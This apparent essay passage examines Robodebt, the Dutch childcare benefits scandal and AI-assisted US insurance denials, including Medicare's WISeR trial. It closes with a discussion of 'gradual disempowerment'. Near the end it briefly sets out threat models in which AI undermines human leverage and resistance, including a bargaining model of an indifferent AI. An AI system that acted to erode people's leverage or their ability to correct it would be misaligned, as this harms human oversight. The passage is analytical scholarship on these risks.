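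People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* cites the commission's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging for all or part of a debt. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney counts 220 rulings against Robodebt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* adds that another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the relevant law.

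The department corrected the debts of people who won at the tribunal but kept pursuing the debts of everyone else. It never appealed the rulings against it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, but an appeal to its higher level would have made the legal question public. Carney thinks the government avoided appeals for that reason. In the 2021 judgment, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the judge said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or taking the question to a court.

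### The court defeat

In 2018 an outside law firm drafted an opinion that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. The departments did not have the opinion finalised or act on it. The following year a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that the court would not uphold averaging, so the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

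Victoria Legal Aid's *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019) describes how Centrelink sent eight letters to an address that Deanna Amato had left. She first heard of her A$2,754 debt in January 2019, when she found that the government had taken her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded body, sued on her behalf that June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November ministers announced that they would stop relying on averaging alone, and on 27 November the government agreed to court orders that Amato's debt was invalid.

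A class action began on the day of the announcement. In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest, and in 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million. The judge called the scheme a "shameful chapter". But he wrote that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy, and he saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

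The commission then obtained more than 958,000 documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Two members of the class action tried to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. The court approved this in June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of that sum as compensation, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). Most can choose either a fixed payment (A$1,000 or A$1,750) or an individual assessment, though those who repaid nothing, or no more than they actually owed, must first show some loss. The court expects the last payments by July 2028. The New Daily puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had hoped for.

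The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because the admissions they and others made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial.

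The royal commission's 57 recommendations included publishing important tribunal decisions on benefits, letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms of automated systems, and giving a public body the power to audit those systems. These three measures would address the secrecy that kept Robodebt going, although the commission thought much would still depend on the government of the day.

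### The Dutch repayment rule

The Dutch government helps working parents pay for childcare. From 2005 the tax authority paid this benefit in advance, and parents had to cover a share of the cost that depended on their income. If they could not prove at the end of the year that they had paid their full share, officials treated them as having had no right to any benefit.

Suppose a year of childcare cost €15,000, the benefit covered €13,500, and a mother owed the other €1,500 but had proof of paying only €1,000. The missing €500 was one-thirtieth of the total cost, so a proportionate rule might have reduced her benefit by one-thirtieth, or €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €13,500, which she had already spent on childcare. A missing signature or an incomplete contract could have the same result.

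Officials enforced the rule more aggressively after 2013, when Dutch television revealed that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the country to claim benefits and leave. Politicians of nearly every party demanded a crackdown. The tax authority set up teams to look for fraud organised by childcare agencies, and these teams often stopped payments to all of an agency's customers before establishing whether any of them had done anything wrong. Officials also decided that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an affordable repayment plan. Families lost savings, jobs and homes.

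### The risk-scoring model

The tax authority also began using a risk model in 2013. The model scored each benefit application by comparing it with past examples of correct and incorrect ones. Staff then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later described large agencies that use data science this way to decide where to direct their attention.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials could legitimately check whether a foreign applicant had a right to live in the country, but they did not need nationality to predict mistakes on a form. The regulator also found that the tax authority had improperly kept and used nationality data in other ways, and fined it €2.75 million in December 2021.

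Amnesty International argued in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model could reinforce itself. If officials check foreign parents more often, they will find more errors among them, and a model that learns from these results may then give foreign parents higher risk scores. Amnesty also reported that reviewers were not told why an application had scored highly. A high score therefore gave them a reason to suspect a family but no particular fact to check.

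But officials, not the model, stopped benefits and calculated debts. The fraud teams also chose many of their targets without the model, sometimes also by nationality. It is unclear how many of the harmed families first came to the authority's attention because of a high score.

### The courts and the parliamentary inquiries

Parents who appealed to the courts usually lost. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held for years that the law required officials to reclaim the whole amount. In October 2019 it ruled instead that officials could consider the circumstances and reclaim less. Parliament had not changed the relevant text in the meantime, so the judges could have ruled this way earlier. The court's president later apologised.

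The Dutch tax authority had also received warnings. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised its disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families who had used an agency in Eindhoven, and called for compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Her superiors disregarded the memo. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented the Eindhoven parents, kept going to court, and two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws gradually forced the release of the documents.

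In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and formed another government. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law") in February 2024. It found that all three branches of the state had failed and warned that the same thing could happen again.

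Compensation has been slow. Since December 2020 the government has offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000. Many were still waiting for a decision on losses above €30,000. Part of the delay comes from assessing each family's losses individually, and the parents should have had that individual attention from the start. The government first set aside €500 million, but later estimates of the cost exceeded €5 billion. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensation.

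### How much of the harm came from the machines

Automation explains much of the scale of Robodebt in Australia. At the old rate, officers would have reviewed fewer than 90,000 files while the scheme ran, about a fifth of the number of people the agency claimed owed debts under it. The agency could have hired more officers, but their wages would have used up much of the expected savings. Officers would also have caught many false debts if they had continued to ask employers for pay records.

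But having staff handle the cases would not have been enough to prevent the unlawful debts. In 2015 the agency ran a manual version of the scheme, and officials still raised debts from averaged income when people did not reply. The calculation is also simple enough to do by hand. People in government decided to treat its result as proof, hid the legal advice and ignored the tribunal, so they bear most of the responsibility for the scheme being illegal and lasting four years.

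The Dutch model had a smaller effect. It helped determine who came under suspicion, and it did so in a discriminatory way, which was a serious harm in itself. But the mother in the example would have lost only a few hundred euros after a false alarm if the rule had been proportionate, whereas the all-or-nothing rule could have cost her €13,500 even if a human investigator had picked her file at random. Most of the financial ruin therefore came from the rule, which officials and judges applied to families whose files they could read.

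The Dutch case shows that human staff do not always soften a harsh rule. Caseworkers and judges reviewed individual families' cases for more than a decade, and those who objected, like Palmen, could not change the policy on their own. The state's need for labour did not protect the parents either, even though the state paid for childcare partly so that they could work.

In both countries, lawyers, judges, journalists and elected politicians brought about the reversal, but it was slow because officials controlled the evidence. Robodebt notices did not explain how the agency had calculated the debt. When Dutch parents finally received their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages.

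## AI review of medical claims in the United States

American health insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for. Unlike Robodebt, these systems usually operate under rules that require a qualified person to approve a refusal, so they show how much protection that person gives. Since January 2026 the federal government has been testing such reviews in traditional Medicare, the part of the programme where it pays for care directly. It pays the reviewing companies a share of the money they save.

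### From request to appeal

Under prior authorization, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. If the insurer refuses, the patient often goes without the treatment. When prior authorization is not required, the doctor treats the patient first and then sends a claim. The insurer may still refuse the claim, which may leave the patient or the doctor with the bill.

In either case, software typically compares requests with the insurer's coverage rules and approves those that clearly meet them. A nurse or doctor working for the insurer reviews the rest. If the insurer refuses a request, the patient's own doctor can send more evidence or argue the case by telephone. The patient can also appeal formally, first to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer.

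People who complain that "an algorithm denied my care" may be describing any of three faults. The insurer may measure success in a way that doesn't match what patients need. The clinician who signs the refusal may not have time to judge it. Or few patients may use their right to appeal. Fixing one of these faults won't necessarily fix the others.

### The record before 2026

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system at the insurer Cigna that compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for it. Company doctors then signed denials for the mismatched claims in batches. Internal records showed that they refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system sped up payments and denied nobody care, because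 it examined claims only after treatment. The records are strong evidence that the doctors' approval was nominal, but they don't show how many of the refusals were wrong.

The dispute over nH Predict concerns Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. The families of two patients who had died sued that November, alleging that UnitedHealth used the predictions to override doctors, that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

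UnitedHealth says the program only guides caregivers and doctors make the coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish any of them.

In October 2024 the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee published figures from the insurers' own documents. UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The figures do not show whether software caused the rise or how many of the extra refusals were mistakes.

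### How WISeR works

Traditional Medicare rarely required approval in advance until 1 January 2026, when CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) lists the treatments chosen for the first year, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, spinal fusion in the neck, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and skin substitutes for wounds. The list excludes emergencies and care given only to hospital inpatients. CMS postponed two of the treatments, including deep brain stimulation, in April 2026, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

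Six technology companies conduct the reviews, one in each state. Their software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it as often as necessary and can ask to discuss it with another clinician. Doctors may also treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

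The companies' pay depends on refusals. CMS counts the refused requests that no later approval or successful appeal has reversed, and multiplies that number by the average amount Medicare recently paid for such claims in that region. It then deducts the share that Medicare's ordinary contractors would have refused anyway, and pays the company a percentage of the rest. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that the ordinary contractors receive only the cost of their reviews. They therefore gain nothing by refusing a claim.

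Suppose a company refuses 100 requests for a treatment that costs $1,000, and 80 of those refusals stand. If the ordinary contractors used to refuse 3 per cent of such claims, the credited saving is $80,000 less 3 per cent, or $77,600. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says companies can earn up to 20 per cent of the savings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. In this example, the company would earn up to $15,520, and each further refusal that stands would add up to $194, whether or not the patient needed the treatment.

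CMS included several safeguards. A company gets only one payment for repeated refusals of the same request within 120 days, and it must return the money if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and adjusts pay for quality, including accuracy and speed. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and found that a low quality score reduces pay by only 5 to 10 per cent. In the example, the company could make up for a 10 per cent cut with nine more refusals that were not overturned. In the multitask model's terms, the company is rewarded more strongly for refusing than for refusing correctly. CMS can also withhold payments or expel a company from the trial, and those threats may matter more than the score.

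### The case for reviewing care in advance

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more when they provide more services. An independent commission that advises Congress estimated that the programme spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no clinical benefit. Some of these services also expose patients to needless risk. For example, randomised trials have found that keyhole surgery to clean out an arthritic knee relieves pain no better than a sham operation.

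CMS also had evidence that prior authorization reduces spending. After the agency required it for five kinds of outpatient procedure, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. Another programme applied it to regular, non-emergency ambulance journeys. An evaluation found no resulting increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, although some patients had lost their rides.

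The ambulance study is the best of this evidence because it measured patients' health as well as money. But Medicare's ordinary contractors reviewed those requests, and they had no stake in the savings. The study therefore supports prior authorization more than WISeR's way of paying reviewers.

Software can also make decisions faster. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, a private insurer, reported that an automated tool immediately answered 88 per cent of requests for hip and knee procedures. This would benefit patients, since most requests don't need much thought.

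Medicare can reduce some of the waste more simply by changing how it pays. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that rising prices drove most of the growth in spending on skin substitutes. On the day WISeR began, CMS changed how it pays for these products nationwide, which it expected to cut spending on them by nearly 90 per cent in 2026. The change is likely to save far more than reviewing individual requests in six states, and it doesn't make patients wait for a decision.

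### Delays and refusals in the first months

The companies were supposed to answer urgent requests within a day and routine ones within three. Internal reports that EFF obtained show the companies often took longer, in one case 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it in late February.

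Hospitals in Washington state reported similar problems. In an April survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that had once taken about two weeks from request to completion were taking four to eight. RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs* adds that the University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days on average for an answer, even to urgent requests, and that hospitals were increasingly scheduling patients by approval date rather than medical urgency. The survey isn't neutral evidence, because hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure and the senator who published the survey opposes the trial. But the government's own letters confirm long delays.

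A rushed start caused much of this. CMS launched the trial six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would have to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Genzeon and Zyter also blamed the strain of the launch, and told CMS they had since fixed most of the problems.

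The records also show that two companies alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate could mean that doctors were ordering a lot of unnecessary treatment or sending incomplete paperwork, or that the company was wrongly refusing requests. CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions".

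The best evidence on how care changed comes from researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota, who used electronic health records to compare the six trial states with the rest of the country from 2024 to June 2026. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients there received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than expected, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

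*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that use of treatments outside the trial did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the new reviews caused the fall. It also notes that the data include patients who are not on Medicare. The reviews did not apply to them, so the fall among people in traditional Medicare was probably larger than these figures suggest.

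Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it could not yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Her co-author Michael Barnett thought doctors might be adapting quickly to the new system. If some doctors stopped ordering these treatments, their patients would not appear in any count of refusals and would have no refusal to appeal. The companies would earn nothing from these cases, because CMS pays them only for requests they refuse.

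### What a signature requires

CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. That rules out refusal by software alone, but it doesn't show how carefully the clinicians read each case. EFF cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them, and says that little is known about the systems these companies use. CMS complained that some of Virtix's decision letters were blank or incomplete. Nobody might have reasoned about those cases, or the software that produces the letters might simply have failed.

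Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to have a doctor or other professional with relevant expertise review any refusal based on medical need before issuing it. In February 2024 CMS told insurers that an algorithm may assist with a decision, but that the decision must rest on the individual patient's circumstances.

Several states have passed stricter laws for the private insurance they regulate. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed and competent clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas bars insurers from making such a refusal "wholly or partly" with an automated system. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

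Signing a refusal every 1.2 seconds would hardly meet Arizona's standard. But none of the three laws sets a minimum time or a maximum caseload, so a regulator would have to prove from internal records that a doctor had not exercised the required judgment. A patient's protection also depends on who provides the insurance. State laws don't govern traditional Medicare, and federal law largely keeps them from governing Medicare Advantage or the plans that many large employers fund themselves.

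### Why appeals reveal so little about mistakes

Few patients appeal when insurers refuse coverage. The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* describes an analysis by Archelle Georgiou, a former healthcare executive, who found from limited data that patients appealed about 7 per cent of refusals and won two-thirds of those appeals. In Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of refused requests and at least partly won more than 80 per cent of those appeals.

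Appeal results alone can't establish whether most of insurers' refusals are wrong. On Georgiou's figures, patients appeal 70 of every 1,000 refusals and win about 47. Nobody has re-examined the other 930, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 4.7 per cent, if all of those were correct, to about 97.7 per cent, if all were wrong.

The success rate of the 70 also doesn't show how many of the other refusals were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and a doctor willing to help, which would make the remaining refusals more accurate than the appealed ones. But some people with equally strong cases are too ill or too confused to appeal. An insurer may also reverse a decision because the doctor has sent a document that was missing the first time, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the original reviewer misjudged the evidence. The families suing UnitedHealth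 make the same unsupported inference when they describe the reversal rate for nH Predict as a 90 per cent error rate.

A better method is to have independent doctors read a random sample of refusals. The inspector general of the federal health department did this for a 2022 report, using 250 refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. About 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the success rate on appeal, but it still amounts to many patients when insurers refuse millions of requests a year. The sample predates much of the recent automation, so the rate may have changed.

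There seems to be no public count of appeals against WISeR refusals. A refusal in advance can't be formally appealed. The doctor must first give the treatment without knowing whether Medicare will pay, submit a claim, and have it denied. If the doctor expects a denial, the patient must receive a notice that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't afford the risk of having to pay for the treatment must rely on the doctor to resubmit the request.

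This also weakens the safeguard in how the companies are paid. A company returns its payment when an appeal succeeds but keeps it when a patient who needed the treatment gives up, because CMS counts that refusal as a saving. Random audits with large penalties would work better than appeals because they would not depend on sick people to find the mistakes.

### Attempts to stop the trial

Doctors and hospitals noticed the delays within weeks, and they had enough influence to get Congress's attention. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. The finding allowed opponents to seek a special vote to overturn it. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up the repeal.

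In June, however, a Republican-led House committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for the WISeR trial. The bill stalled, and a temporary funding law kept the trial running until at least 11 December 2026. Democrats, who have led opposition to the trial, take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January.

Congress has been more united about private insurers. On 2 December the House passed a bill on Medicare Advantage by voice vote, but the Senate has not yet acted on it. According to LegiList's *Improving Seniors’ Timely Access to Care Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would require insurers to report what share of requests they approve and how long they take to decide, and the government would publish this information. The government would also have to report on how decisions made with AI affect patients' access to care. The bill would not apply to WISeR.

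Much of what the public knows about the trial comes from EFF's lawsuit, which sought documents and did not challenge the programme. The released records include a planning paper from June 2025 that lists services CMS might add in later years, such as cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Waiting several weeks for these services would be much more dangerous than waiting that long for most steroid injections.

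## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Medicare's trial of AI review is less than a year old, but the other institutions have longer records. The table compares all eight cases on four questions.

| Case | Did a measure displace the purpose? | Main driver | Who saw it, and could they undo it? | What restrained or reversed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German civil service, 1933–45 | Mostly no: the leaders wanted the harm | Command, with agencies competing for Hitler's favour | Officials and policemen saw it, but superiors could replace anyone who refused alone | Military defeat, after 12 years |
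| China's grain quotas | Yes: millions starved while officials met quotas based on old or false figures | Command, with officials competing to please Mao | Villagers and local officials saw it, but only the top leaders could end it | The leaders themselves, about two years after famine spread |
| England's New Poor Law | Largely: a falling number of people on relief came to count as success | Command, and convenience for officials | Guardians, newspapers and the poor saw it, but most of the poor could not vote | Local evasion from the start, new schemes from 1906, final repeal after 114 years |
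| Private equity nursing homes | The owners wanted profit all along, and patients' risk of death rose by about 11 per cent | Competition for investors' money | Researchers and regulators saw it, but residents could do little | Inspections; Congress and the courts stopped a stricter staffing rule |
| English waiting-time targets | Partly: waits fell, but some hospitals gamed the figures or neglected other care | Command | Staff, relatives and auditors saw it, and ministers could change the targets | Complaints and inquiries; star ratings ended in 2005, but targets remain |
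| Law school rankings | Partly: scholarships went to high scorers instead of poorer students | Competition | Deans saw it but could not safely act alone | A boycott changed the formula after 32 years, but scholarships hardly changed |
| Australian and Dutch welfare debts | Yes: officials pursued false or ruinous debts | Expected savings in Australia, a fraud crackdown in the Netherlands | Staff, lawyers and ombudsmen saw it, but senior officials ignored them | Courts, journalists and parliaments, after 4 years in Australia and 14 in the Netherlands |
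| American medical claims | Unclear: care was delayed, but nobody knows how many refusals were wrong | Convenience, and payment for refusals | Doctors saw it within weeks, but few patients appeal | Nothing decisive yet |

### Harm from a measure and loss of control

In most of these cases, a rule, price or measure hurt people. This is good evidence that institutions follow a bad measure when they gain from it, which is one step in the disempowerment argument, but much weaker evidence that people then lose the power to correct those institutions.

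Chinese villagers, most of the English poor and the victims of the Nazis had no lawful way to change the rules that hurt them, but the measures had not caused this. The Communist party had already shut out its rivals, most English labourers had never had a vote, and the Nazis deliberately took away their victims' rights. In the other five cases, people could still vote, sue, publish and lobby. They were often slow to succeed, partly because officials or owners held the evidence, but Australian ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time.

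Gradual disempowerment requires harm that also removes the means of correcting it. The clearest example is the rule that took the parliamentary vote from anyone who accepted poor relief, so the people who knew the workhouse best had no say in choosing the Parliament that kept it. China's purge of Peng Dehuai similarly gave other officials more reason to hide the hunger. The nursing-home industry, which gets most of its revenue from the government, went to court to stop the government from requiring more staff. These examples make it plausible that a harm can weaken the means of correcting it, but correction did not become permanently impossible in any of them.

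### Command, competition and convenience

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cause most of the harm, but in these cases government orders caused more of it. Competition was the main cause only for the law schools and the nursing homes. Rivalry among officials also made matters worse in Nazi Germany and in China's provinces, but in each place they were competing for one leader's approval.

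Competition seems harder to reverse. Mao and his colleagues could cut the grain quotas, and Australia's ministers could abandon income averaging, but nobody had similar authority over the law schools. Even after most of the famous schools had denounced the ranking, each school still had a reason to pay for high test scores.

Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Poor Law is evidence against one. Parliament could have repealed the law in any session but took 114 years to do so, largely because the people who paid for relief had votes long before most of the people who needed it.

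The length of a reversal also depends on the starting point. The Dutch reversal took 14 years from the introduction of the benefit, but six from the crackdown on fraud. Even a quick reversal can come after great harm. China's was the quickest, and its famine killed millions.

Robodebt suggests that even a shortcut adopted for convenience becomes hard to abandon once other plans depend on it. The government had already counted on the savings, and admitting the error meant refunding hundreds of thousands of people.

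### What large institutions leave out

Most of the cases also share what complex-systems researchers call coarse-graining, which means describing something complicated by a few of its features and ignoring the rest. Large institutions cannot work without it. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that prices, election results, government statistics and AI language models are all summaries of this kind. A baker, for example, needs to know the price of flour but not how farmers grew the wheat. The paper calls these summaries "lossy" because nobody can reconstruct the full details from them.

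Robodebt went wrong because officials inferred fortnightly earnings from a yearly total. The total was accurate, but a person could have reached it through steady wages or by working for only half the year.

A man who refused the workhouse might have found a job or might be going hungry, and a nursing home's profit might come from good management or from employing too few nurses. The people harmed are usually those whose situation differs from what officials or owners assume. A whole economy can be harmed in the same way. Farrell and colleagues point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

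People fight over which details to ignore, because the choice can be worth a lot of money. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators mixed good wheat with poor so that the mixture barely qualified for the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system looked so technical.

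Coarse-graining does not explain every case. Officials used the registers to find German Jews, so their suffering did not come from officials knowing too little about them. Ignoring details can also protect people, as the British pension rules of 1908 mostly did by leaving out officials' moral judgments.

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, former US Navy secretary Danzig (2022) makes a similar comparison. In his account, markets, bureaucracies and machines all reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices, forms or bits, and find patterns in them without understanding the context. People at first regard each system as a neutral tool and come to depend on it. When it fails, they see the values built into it and demand regulation. Danzig expects AI to follow the same course, but warns that people had centuries to develop controls on markets and bureaucracies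 and will have much less time with AI.

The Andover workhouse scandal fits this account, since Parliament replaced the Poor Law commissioners two years later. The nursing home case fits it less well, because opponents defeated the federal staffing minimum. Failures seem to produce demands for regulation much more reliably than they produce lasting regulation. Farrell and colleagues stress that safeguards such as libel law and deposit insurance came from sustained efforts by people inside and outside the institutions, rather than emerging on their own.

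### Evidence that bureaucracy improved government

Eight notorious cases cannot show how often formal procedure does harm, and they may also make correction look more common than it is. Robodebt is well documented because lawsuits and a royal commission forced the government to release its files. Few people would know about a similar scheme that nobody had successfully challenged.

Broader studies of government are more favourable to bureaucracy. Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, asked 126 experts about the main economic agencies in 35 developing countries, including whether officials had to pass exams and whether they could expect a long career with promotion. Evans and Rauch combined the answers to ten questions into a "Weberianness" scale. Countries with higher scores tended to grow faster between 1970 and 1990, with a correlation of 0.67.

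After allowing for each country's initial income and schooling, they found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 0.6 standard deviations more growth. The figure fell to about 0.25 when they also allowed for the exceptional growth of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so much of the association reflected the difference between East Asia and everywhere else.

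Later research casts more doubt on the link. According to a summary from Lund University, Agnes Cornell, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell used data going back as far as 1789 and concluded that earlier comparisons between countries had "vastly overstated" the relationship. They also concluded that any effect may be short-term and stronger in recent decades.

Evans and Rauch did not measure how closely officials followed rules, and they warned that deciding by rules might help up to a point and then make an office rigid. Their result therefore supports hiring officials on merit and giving them secure careers, but it is not evidence for the kind of rule that did harm in China or Australia.

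An American reform allows a closer test. For much of the nineteenth century, the party that won the presidency gave federal jobs to its supporters. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive exams, at first only in larger offices, so researchers can compare the offices it covered with those it did not.

*Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2023) studied civil service reform at post offices in more than 2,300 cities. Delivery errors fell by 15 to 20 per cent where the reform applied, although the background of the staff did not change significantly. The improvement was greatest in election years, when many clerks and carriers would previously have lost their jobs, so keeping experienced staff seems to have mattered more than testing new ones. In the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), Xu calls power over hiring and firing a "double-edged sword",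 because politicians can use it to carry out their plans or abuse it for private political gain. The Nazis' first civil service law, which let the government dismiss officials at will, is an extreme example of such abuse.

The customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue, seems to have gained less. In *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, Moreira and Pérez (2021) found that new employees in the posts covered by exams were more likely to have held professional jobs, and that two-year turnover fell by 27 per cent. Yet the reformed districts did not collect more revenue per dollar spent. One reason may be that the Act exempted posts below a certain salary. The districts got around the exams by nearly doubling the share of their staff in those posts.

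The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Aneja and Xu point out that the customs estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement as large as the one they found. Revenue per dollar also does not measure how quickly or accurately customs officials worked. Together, the studies suggest that secure careers can improve a public service, though a partial reform may achieve little. Job security may also make it safer for officials to object. Lothar Kreyssig, the judge who tried to stop the killing of his wards, lost his post but kept his pension.

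### Resistance and leverage

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment portray people as far too passive. He criticises the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says both include only feedback that speeds up the decline, as when a company's wealth buys policies that make it wealthier, and leave out feedback that could slow or reverse it, such as strikes, protest movements and open conflict.

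Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently because their institutions differ. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a break in policy before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". He cites hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI training data, and strikes over AI in creative industries as early signs of resistance.

The eight cases support much of this. People objected or refused to cooperate in all of them, and governments changed course in several. Responses to similar problems also varied by place. For example, Scotland and Wales declined to copy England's system of hospital targets.

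People seldom organised before serious harm had occurred, apart from the northern English towns that delayed the New Poor Law. Resistance could also backfire. The machine-breaking of 1830, which Jedlička cites as an example of organised resistance, helped prepare the way for the New Poor Law. The nursing-home owners were also organised, and they won. Jedlička expects people whose living depends on AI to defend it, and concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also warns that past escapes don't guarantee future ones.

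Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, protests and revolution. They argue that AI would weaken all three, because employers could replace strikers and governments could detect and stop unrest before it spread. They give little evidence for this, but Jedlička cannot refute it just by adding more examples of past protest, because those protesters had sources of power that AI might remove.

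Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to make the point about power more precise. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without an agreement. If AI does not care about people, people can be sure of staying as well off as before only while they have leverage over it. They have leverage if the AI depends on what they supply, or if they can inflict losses on it that are large compared with what it can produce.

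The same reasoning helps explain why China's peasants gained so little from being needed. Suppose a village and a state are dividing 100 units of grain, and the state gets nothing unless the villagers work. Each side receives what it would have without an agreement, plus half of the joint gain from agreeing. If the villagers could leave and earn 40 units' worth elsewhere, agreement adds 60 units, so they get 40 plus 30, or 70. If the state stops them from leaving and they would have nothing without an agreement, they get 50. If it also punishes refusal with a loss worth 20 units, they get only 40, even though the state needs their work just as much as in the other two cases.

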